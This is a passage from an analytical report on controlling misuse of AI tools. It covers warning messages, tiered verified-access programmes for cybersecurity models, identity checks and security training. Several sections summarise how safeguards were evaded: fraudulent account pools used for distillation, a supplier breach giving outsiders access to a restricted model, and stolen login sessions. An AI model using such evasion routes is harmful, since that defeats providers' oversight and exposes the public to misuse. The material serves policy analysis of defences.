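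This test compared two wordings, so it doesn't measure how much a warning achieves compared with none. Umbach and colleagues, three of whom work at Google, could follow people only within a single session. News events, including the arrest of a former Danish politician, also distorted the comparison for a couple of weeks. Google already filters this material out of its results, so the warning works alongside a restriction. Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a help link.

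The pornography site Pornhub has used similar warnings in the UK. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, report about 4.4 million warnings between 2021 and 2023. More than 99.8% of sessions never triggered one, and of those that did, almost 82% triggered only one. The researchers had no data from before the warnings began, so they can't tell how many of these people would have stopped anyway. Some of the search terms that triggered warnings were also ambiguous.

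A chatbot that offered users help gives a slightly better test, because its operators switched it off for about a month. In July 2021, before the chatbot existed, 0.101% of searches triggered a warning. The share fell to 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and rose to 0.088% in July 2023, when it was off. These figures are consistent with a modest effect, though other changes to the website from year to year could also explain them.

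Deterrence should be weakest on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, varied the warnings on a Tor search engine over 140 days, during which more than 3 million searches triggered a warning. The rate of clicks on self-help resources rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it, and messages about harm did best. The threat of arrest is evidently not the only thing that influences people. However, these figures only measure help-seeking, and some of the people who sought help may have gone on to offend.

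None of this research tested warnings in an AI tool. The nearest equivalent would be a chatbot that answers a beginner's request for attack code by explaining the law and pointing to legal ways of learning security, much as the police adverts did. A user who made such a request would see the warning in the reply, whereas they might miss an advert.

### Determined attackers

Shaping use does little against someone who has already made up their mind. Collier and colleagues accept that adverts may not affect people who already use booters. On Pornhub, Scanlan and colleagues identified 5,637 sessions in which warnings seemed to make no difference. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite experiments that showed warning banners to hackers who broke into decoy computers. The banners didn't reduce the number of break-ins, although they may have shortened them. Some of the "hackers" may have been automated programs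 that can't be deterred.

For some kinds of harm, this is an acceptable loss. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), a blog post about the research on police takedowns in *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025), predicts that police probably can't eliminate booters for good. It adds that if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals, "that alone would be a win".

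This reasoning depends on casual users doing much of the damage. Suppose 95 casual users misuse a tool and do one unit of harm each, while five determined users do two units each, for a total of 105. Warnings that stop half the casual users prevent 45% of the harm. If each determined user does 100 units instead, the total is 595, and the same warnings prevent only 8%, about half as much as stopping one determined user would.

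## The case for granting access on conditions

Warnings do little to stop determined attackers, and careless users can still pass an identity check. Some AI companies and researchers therefore want to combine the two approaches by verifying users, binding them to rules, and monitoring whether they comply. Users who pass get access to more of the tool than the public does, and they can lose that access later. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle as "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

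People who favor granting access on conditions think that verifying a user's identity isn't enough, since an approved user may still be malicious or careless. They also think training needs to be backed by checks, since an employee can otherwise ignore a course on acceptable use without consequence.

Supporters expect restricting access and shaping use to make each other more effective. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that identity checks make a ban harder to escape, because a banned user has to pass the check again to return. Vetting also gives the company a stated purpose against which to check later requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access for the most capable systems, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. If someone uses a stolen key, however, the logs will identify the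 key's owner instead.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how this could work for each request. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous could both ask which features of the virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An attacker can break an obviously harmful request into a series of harmless-looking questions and invent a job title in the chat, but a biosafety certificate is harder to fake. Experts would sort sensitive topics into categories and set a check for each. Basic biology would need no check, gene-editing protocols would need proof of identity, and viral surface proteins would need the certificate. If the user lacked the right credential, the system would refuse or, if the answer's category was unclear, log more and review the answer before releasing it.

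According to Wybitul, a commercial identity check costs under $2 per user. Even a crude version of the scheme that required credentials for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries. The scheme is a proposal, with no field data to support it.

Wybitul also argues that the scheme needn't make anyone worse off, provided the company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse. This is true for lawful users, who gain a way around a refusal. The effect on safety depends on what the company did before. The check reduces danger if the company used to answer these requests for everyone, but adds danger if it used to refuse everyone, because any malicious user who passes now gets help that was previously refused. The two largest programmes of this kind start from refusal, so they allow some extra misuse in exchange for more defensive work.

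### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic loosens its cybersecurity safeguards for security professionals it has verified. On 6 October 2026 it replaced the verification programme's single level of access with three tiers and began moving the members of Project Glasswing, the small group that got Claude Mythos first, into the top one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the tiers as follows, where a "red team" is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission.

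| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

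All tiers give access to the same models and differ only in which cybersecurity requests the safeguards allow. Approved testers still face the usual blocks on biology. Developers who only want to review code or fix known flaws don't need the programme.

Higher tiers of access require much more evidence. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, an employer's own team must also prove that the employer has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a scheme that has paid people to report flaws for at least a year. The team must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves each test in advance, and show evidence of its skill. An established testing firm can qualify with a single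 credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted report, work order or client reference. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews applications for the top tier with the US government.

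On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the organisation's seat limit, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within it.

Account security requirements also vary by tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must be one that a fake login page can't capture, and long-lived keys will no longer work. The two higher tiers already require that stronger login, as well as devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on (one login for all the organisation's tools) and malware protection.

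Anthropic's developer platform enforces some of these conditions, for instance by accepting only keys that expire within a week. Others, such as background checks, depend on the organisation's assurance that it meets them. Expiring keys would have hampered the activist who spent a month attacking European parties and media through stolen keys, although someone who keeps finding new ones could continue.

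The conduct rules ban some activities in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious purpose

By default, members may work only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. They need separate approval to serve clients, which Anthropic aims to decide on in about a week. Anthropic will consider a service whose staff run the model and hand over finished work, or a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies these limits on the grounds that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm, but can do far less with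 a product that returns only a patch or an alert.

Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from this requirement for its Mythos or Fable models can stay exempt for internal work, which leaves Anthropic less data to examine if someone abuses one of those accounts.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Red Team reviews are running past their two-week target because of high demand. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promised all applicants a reply within seven business days. It also listed reasons for refusal, including the risk that a government could compel an organisation to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

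### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It called the programme an "identity and trust-based framework", and approved users still had to follow its ordinary usage policies. In April, OpenAI announced participants including Bank of America, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* later described three levels of access: the standard GPT-5.5 model, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks.

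In August OpenAI reorganised the levels into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It says Blue is for work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Red is for advanced authorised testing. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. Unlike Anthropic's tiers, Blue and Red also give access to different models. Red includes a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, which in effect creates a third tier. The newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards under Blue.

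A mistaken approval for Red matters much more than one for Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still declines most of these requests.

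Individuals go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* states that the identity company Persona verifies organisations, and that OpenAI then decides whether they are eligible and suitable. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. At least once, OpenAI has found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the individuals affected, and asked them to apply again.

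Approved organisations also sign a contract. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay-language application form, includes the English text of the terms that applied just before the August reorganisation. Customers could give access only to staff who needed it, and couldn't share it with or sell it to anyone else without written consent. They had to tell OpenAI immediately if they suspected that an outsider was using their credentials. They were responsible for everything done with those credentials, and had to cover third parties' claims arising from use that broke the terms, without the usual cap on liability. OpenAI could cut them off without a refund. These terms gave firms a strong reason to protect their credentials, because they might have to pay for an intruder's attack.

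According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, individual members using the company's most permissive models had to turn on a stricter login setting from 1 June 2026, while organisations could instead attest that they had phishing-resistant login. OpenAI says the setting turns off passwords, login codes sent by email or text, and account recovery by email.

From 1 September, individuals also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Existing members had until 1 October. The secret on the device can't be copied or backed up, so a credential saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Members who stop meeting the requirement can lose their approval, and must repeat the identity check when they reapply.

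A hardware key protects the login page, but it would not have helped the developers who left API keys in public code, because an API key works without a login. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, which makes a stolen API key useless to most outsiders.

### What each condition does

OpenAI lists its controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Each condition in the two programmes governs who gets access, how accounts are secured or how users behave.

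| Purpose | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selects people | Identity or business check, proof of security work, background checks, seat limits, government review for the top tier | Identity or business check, suitability review, minimum age, separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Secures accounts | Phishing-resistant login, expiring or disabled API keys, controlled devices | Hardware keys for individuals, single sign-on for Red, approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
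| Governs conduct | Banned uses, own systems only by default, data retention for monitoring, withdrawal of access | Ban on cyber abuse, authorised systems only, monitoring, duty to report misuse, suspension and liability |

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) puts verifying users and managing their credentials in one category. Treating them separately is useful because verifying users doesn't stop an outsider from stealing a verified person's account. Some conditions serve more than one purpose. A seat limit mainly determines who gets access, but it also leaves fewer accounts to steal. Retaining data helps a company enforce its rules and may also help it detect that a stranger has taken over an account.

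Neither programme requires applicants to take a course. Anthropic accepts professional certificates as evidence of skill, which selects people who were trained elsewhere. Most of the conduct rules deal with deliberate violations. The threat of suspension does little to prevent accidental ones, such as a tester mistyping an address and attacking a stranger's server.

OpenAI does more to prevent mistakes through its defaults. Looser safeguards apply only after an administrator enables them, and people using its coding tool Codex must then switch them on themselves. It also steers Codex users towards a setting that reviews risky actions before the tool carries them out. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a pilot that combines access with guided training for US public bodies and water utilities. But on the whole, both programmes put more effort into deciding who gets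 access than into helping honest users avoid mistakes.

The companies also disagree about whom to trust. OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among its members, while Anthropic treats organisations that mainly serve those customers as a higher risk. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this ability to choose among defenders as a new power centre in the industry.

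### Do approved users misuse the tools less?

No public data appear to show that conditions on access reduce misuse. In September 2026 OpenAI said that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. That figure measures how many people have access, not how they behave. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but that, with other safeguards, they meaningfully reduce the risk. It gives no figure for the reduction. Known breaches of restricted access show that such schemes can fail, but not how often.

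Access schemes in other fields also tend not to measure results. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI and found that seven reported no measure of use or outcomes.

Even if the companies published misuse rates, simply comparing members with other users would be misleading. The companies pick members who are unlikely to offend, so a low rate among them could come entirely from selection. Required data retention could raise the measured rate by making members' misuse easier to detect. A better test would follow accounts across a change in the rules. OpenAI could compare takeovers of individual accounts before and after the hardware-key deadline, using organisations' accounts as a control group because the rule didn't apply to them. Anthropic could run a similar test around its 15 December change.

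### A worked comparison

Without such data, an example with invented numbers can at least show what the choice depends on. Suppose a tool causes 1,000 units of harm a year: 600 from careless users, 300 from malicious users and 100 from outsiders on approved accounts. A gate checks users' identity only before they get access. A training scheme teaches all users and excludes none. Conditional access checks identity, secures accounts and monitors conduct but, like the two real programmes, requires no training course. Each measure's burden is the expense of running it plus the lawful work it prevents, in the same units as the harm.

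| All figures invented | Gate | Training | Conditional access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless harm prevented | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Malicious harm prevented | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Outsiders' harm prevented | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Yearly cost | 60 | 30 | 160 |
| **Net benefit, mix of 600, 300 and 100** | **120** | **100** | **140** |
| **Net benefit, mix of 900, 50 and 50** | **−30** | **155** | **−50** |

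In the first mix, conditional access prevents 30 units of careless harm, 210 of malicious harm and 60 of harm from outsiders, for a total of 300. Subtracting its downsides leaves 140, so it ranks first, followed by the gate and then training.

If careless users instead cause 900 of the 1,000 units of harm, and malicious users and outsiders cause 50 each, the ranking reverses completely. Training comes first with a net benefit of 155, while conditional access prevents only 110 units of harm at a cost of 160. The first mix of harms might fit a tool for writing exploits, and the second an office chatbot.

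The measures can also be combined. In the first mix, adding training to conditional access prevents about another 118 units for 30, which is well worth it. In the second, adding conditional access to training prevents about another 98 units for 160, which isn't. (Both sums assume that each measure works equally well on whatever harm the other leaves.)

The ranking in the first mix is also sensitive to the assumptions. If training prevented more than about 27% of the harm from careless use, instead of 20%, it would rank above conditional access. If malicious users got past identity checks more easily, so that the gate stopped 40% of their harm and conditional access stopped 50%, the net benefits would be 100 for training, 80 for conditional access and 60 for the gate.

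## Do identity checks keep misusers out?

In the worked comparison, a gate's ranking depended on how many malicious users get past it, a number AI companies don't appear to have published. Arithmetic can't supply that number, but it can show how much even a good check would harm lawful users and why the answer depends so heavily on who applies.

### When misusers are rare

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 100 are malicious. The company checks everyone's identity, and the check catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly rejects 1% of the lawful ones. It stops 90 malicious users and lets 10 through. It also rejects 9,999 lawful users, so fewer than 1% of the people it rejects are malicious.

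The general formula is:

Lawful users refused per misuser stopped = (false rejection rate ÷ catch rate) × (lawful applicants ÷ malicious applicants)

In this example, the check shuts out (0.01 ÷ 0.9) × 9,999, or about 111, lawful users for each misuser it stops. It is worthwhile only if stopping one misuser prevents more harm than those 111 users lose by being shut out. To reduce the number to one through accuracy alone, the company would have to wrongly reject only about one lawful user in 11,000.

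Now suppose the company leaves the chatbot open and applies the same check to 10,000 people who ask for its strongest functions.

| Who faces the check | Malicious applicants | Misusers stopped | Lawful users refused | Lawful users refused per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 users | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| 10,000 applicants, misusers as rare as before | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 111 |
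| 10,000 applicants, including 20 of the 100 misusers | 20 | 18 | 100 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 applicants, including all 100 misusers | 100 | 90 | 99 | 1.1 |

A smaller queue does not improve the ratio by itself, as the second row shows, although it spares many people the check. The ratio improves when misusers make up a larger share of the queue, which is likely if they need the restricted functions and have to apply to get them. Checking only people who apply for restricted functions also means that those refused can still use the ordinary chatbot. A company can spend days on each application, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their upper tiers, which should reduce both kinds of error. The same arithmetic applies to companies that screen customers ordering DNA.

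In the third row, the 80 misusers who never apply can still use the ordinary chatbot, so a narrow gate protects only against harm that requires the functions behind it.

The example also gives each misuser only one attempt. If a refused applicant can return under a new name, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of getting in is 52% after seven attempts and about 90% after 22. A check that catches 90% of misusers' applications can therefore keep out only a small share of the misusers who keep reapplying.

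### What the check examines

Some ordinary Claude users face the same kind of photo ID check as individual applicants to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, or during routine checks on the platform. Persona, which also verifies organisations for OpenAI, runs the ID check.

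An identity check establishes who someone is. It can catch people who use a false name or whom the company has already banned, and it may deter people who don't want their name on file. But someone with a genuine passport and no record will pass, whatever they plan to do. It is therefore generous to assume that an identity check alone, with no review of the applicant's purpose or past requests, would catch 90% of malicious users.

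Lawful users can fail an identity check for reasons such as a blurry photo or an expired document. Anthropic says a retry fixes most of these failures. The company also limits how many people face the check. When it changed its privacy policy in June 2026, a spokesperson said the ID requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Checking only flagged accounts works like a narrow tier, because misusers should be more common in that group.

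It is unknown how often the check wrongly excludes people. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) relays complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who lost their accounts after verifying their identity. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

The closest figures to an error rate cover bans of all kinds. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of bans). Anthropic (2025) reported 1,500 reversals out of 1.1 million bans for the same months of 2024. The reversals are a minimum count of mistaken bans, since some wrongly banned users will not have appealed. The false rejection rate in the example above is a share of lawful users, not of bans, so these figures don't measure it.

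### Fraudulent accounts

The clearest failures of identity checks come from Chinese companies' campaigns to copy Claude by distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The average is roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have passed for busy customers.

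Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a working identity check would have refused all of these customers. Whenever it banned an account, another took its place. The people setting up the accounts most often exploited Anthropic's arrangements for students, security researchers and startups. This is a problem for the restrictive view, because proposals for vetting rely on affiliations like a university or a security project. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for all three groups.

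By September, Anthropic had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts in one ten-day operation. Better detection may explain part of the increase since February, and these are one company's accusations against its competitors. Even so, thousands of false customers were evidently still getting accounts months after the tightening.

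All of this happened on models open to the general public. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations can use. This fits the case for restricting access but is only weak evidence for it, because a lab that needs millions of answers would be conspicuous on a service with so few customers and might not try.

Limiting what customers can extract from a model seems to have worked much better than checking who they are. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes the drop to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the working a model produces before its answer.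 These safeguards still help when Anthropic is wrong about who a customer is.

Classifiers also produce false alarms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers' false-positive rate is below 0.1% and that customers may have to pay for requests the system blocks. At a rate of 0.1%, the classifiers would wrongly refuse 1,000 of every million lawful requests. Losing one answer harms a customer less than losing an account, so a company can tolerate more of these errors.

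Safeguards on the model can also push misusers to other models. According to Anthropic's September account, the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, a publicly available model with stronger safeguards, and eventually gave up. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

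### Outsiders behind approved customers

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group from a private chat channel about unreleased models began using it. They got in through the environment of one of Anthropic's suppliers, apparently with help from a contractor's employee. They were still using the model two weeks later, when they demonstrated it live to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the supplier's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

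The outsiders gained access to the model because the supplier's security failed, probably with an insider's help. No applicant had deceived Anthropic about who they were, and the outsiders didn't pose as any of the roughly 50 organisations with permission to use the model. The group described its motive as curiosity and apparently launched no cyberattacks, but that was luck, since nobody had vetted its members' intentions.

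Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies. An example with invented numbers shows why he may be right. If 5,000 people have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 39%. With 500 people it is about 5%. Even when only 50 organisations are approved, the risk depends on how many people in them have access, which is a good reason for the seat limits Anthropic has since imposed on its upper tiers.

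In August 2026 Anthropic began locking some users out of their accounts because malware on their computers had copied their login sessions. This kind of malware usually arrives with an unofficial download, and one victim traced the infection to a pirated game. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explains that a stolen session gets around two-factor login because the real user has already completed it. Anthropic signed the victims out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges.

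This was a failure of account security that began on the users' own machines. Every victim could have passed an identity check by showing a valid passport and matching the photo. Teaching people to avoid pirated software, shortening sessions, or tying each session to a single device might have prevented some of these thefts.

Supplier and account failures can also happen together. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who took a company's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company that owned the key had done nothing wrong at sign-up and may not have been the one that lost it.

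### What banks have got for their money

Banking is a good test of whether identity checks reliably keep criminals out, because banks have far more experience of identifying customers than AI companies do. US law has required banks to keep records of customers' accounts and report large cash transactions since 1970, and a 2001 law added wider duties to investigate customers.

The best-known assessment of anti-money-laundering rules, Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), concludes that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, at a cost to businesses of over $300 billion.

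Other estimates differ, but they also suggest that the system works poorly. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite a 2011 figure of 0.2% from the UN's drugs and crime office and a 2016 figure of 1.1% from Europol, the highest they found. Based on an industry survey, they put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion two years earlier. That total covers much more than identity checks.

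All the percentages are uncertain because governments know roughly how much they seize but can only guess how much criminals make. Standard Chartered's *How to Effectively Tackle Financial Crime in 2020* (2020) repeats a UN estimate that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year. Dividing Pol's $3 billion by those totals gives 0.375% and 0.15%. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but it is hard to avoid concluding that authorities intercept a tiny share, since the criminal total would have to be only $30 billion for the share to reach 10%.

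A tiny interception rate does not necessarily mean that the checks have failed. If they deterred every launderer, there would be nothing to seize and the rate would be useless as a measure. Judge and Kashyap make this point, and Pol (2018), in *Uncomfortable truths?*, calls the rate only an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Comparing compliance costs with money recovered has a similar flaw, because the rules exist to prevent crime, not to raise revenue. But nobody measures the crime prevented. One of the main complaints in Pol's 2020 paper is that the system has never had specific, measurable targets for reducing crime.

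Judge and Kashyap have "no doubt" that the rules deter some crime, although they admit that this involves speculating about a world without them. They have firmer evidence that banks' reports help investigations. A US government audit surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six law enforcement agencies. At every agency, most respondents had used the reports to start or assist new investigations, and 72% overall had used them in existing ones. Over three years, the US tax agency's criminal investigators found a related report on the main suspect in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution.

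The 83% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many suspects would have a report on file whether or not it helped anyone catch them. US financial businesses filed 3.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996, and the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions has never risen with inflation. The survey is better evidence, because investigators said what they used.

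Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, tested financial firms' customer checks with an experiment. They set up twelve companies and emailed about 12,000 banks and other financial firms around the world to ask for an account, assigning the companies to the firms at random. They varied where each company was registered and how its email was worded, so that some applicants looked far riskier than others by regulators' criteria. Under international rules, banks should scrutinise risky customers more closely, but the differences in risk barely changed firms' willingness to offer an account. The size of the business on offer, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, also made little difference.

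Findley and colleagues think that large organisations handle complicated judgements by following standard scripts, so a junior employee applies much the same procedure to everyone. Their experiment measured willingness to offer an account, and a bank might still have rejected a risky company after seeing its paperwork. But random assignment makes the experiment much stronger evidence than the interception rates. The result should also worry an AI company that expects to vet thousands of applicants, because staff with a long queue have a strong incentive to follow a script.

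Judge and Kashyap describe how closer scrutiny of banks also encouraged criminals to use less closely supervised money transfer businesses, much as Zhipu moved on to models with weaker safeguards.

AI companies that host their own models have a clear advantage over banks because they can examine the request itself, while a bank sees amounts, dates and names and has to guess what a payment is for. But banks face huge fines for negligence, whereas AI companies' checks are still largely voluntary.

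### What a leaky gate still does

Supporters of identity checks can accept most of this record and still want the checks. They argue that even checks some misusers evade leave evidence, allow bans and make misuse more expensive.

The evidence for attribution is good. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of its senior staff. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, at least one of which was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages. However, the useful clues came from registration details, payments, network addresses and patterns of use, which a company can collect without checking identity documents. These cases therefore support requiring accounts and keeping logs much more than they support document checks.

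Bans work less well on organised groups. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The full report describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban. Some groups also use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so losing one account may do little to stop them.

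Companies can make bans more effective by acting together and by targeting whole organisations. A lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a scam network in Cambodia, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and OpenAI passed what it learned to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of suspicious accounts before it acts, so that it can remove them together. A document check could help if it made banned people easier to recognise when they returned, but neither company has published evidence that it does.

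If each attempt to open a false account costs $5 and the identity check stops 90% of attempts, a successful account costs $50 on average. The 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool would then cost $250,000, a minor expense for a company of that size. For a bored teenager who wants a single account, $50 and about ten false identities may well be too much trouble. Most of the check's benefit would come from deterring people like that, who give up without leaving any record.

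## Does training change what people do?

Employers who train staff in the careful use of AI tools assume that people who learn a rule will follow it. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on *phishing*, fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or typing their password into a fake page. An employer can send staff a harmless imitation and record who falls for it, which is much easier than finding out who has pasted a client's file into a chatbot. Phishing also threatens AI accounts, since an outsider can log in with a stolen password.

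Security training mostly takes two forms. One is a compulsory online course, usually taken once a year. The other is *embedded phishing training*, a lesson that appears when an employee clicks a simulated fraudulent email. Its supporters expect people to learn best right after a mistake.

### A trial at a hospital system

The most detailed test comes from UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight months of simulated phishing there in 2023, covering 19,789 employees. Each month the organisation sent its staff one fake email, using ten different emails in all, and anyone who clicked the link failed.

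The organisation divided them at random into five groups of about 3,950. In four of the groups, people who fell for an email saw a lesson, which was either a page of tips or a set of interactive questions, and either general or adapted to that email. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error page. Because the groups were assigned at random, any difference between them too large to be chance should come from the lessons.

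The trained groups did only slightly better than the control group. Their failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, and their odds of failing were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The content of the email mattered far more. A request to reset an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a message about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. Training made almost no difference with the vacation email, which 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group clicked on. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

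An improvement this small does little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose 14% of untrained staff and 12.3% of trained staff fall for an email, close to the averages in this trial. If the attacker writes to 20 people, the chance of at least one click is 95% without training and 93% with it. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may get more for their money from hardware login keys, or from password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website.

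The yearly course showed no benefit, although the evidence is weaker. Every employee had to take it, so the researchers had no untrained group and instead compared people by how long ago they had finished it. Staff who had completed the course in the past month failed about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier. This comparison would miss a benefit that lasts for years. But employers repeat the course every year because they expect its effect to fade, and if it did, recent trainees should have done better.

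### Most people close the lesson

The lessons may have achieved so little because few employees read them. Depending on the version, between 37% and 51% of sessions were recorded as lasting zero seconds, although some browsers may have blocked the timer. More than half ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. They completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so fatigue from repeated lessons doesn't explain the low rate.

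Embedded training also reaches few people at a time. In a typical month, only the roughly 10% of staff who clicked on a phishing email received it. Yet hundreds of employees who had avoided seven of these emails in a row fell for the eighth.

The trial therefore measured the effect of offering lessons that most people ignore, and it provides weaker evidence about how the lessons affect people who finish them. Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than employees who were shown one and never completed it. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful people who would have spotted the next fake email anyway.

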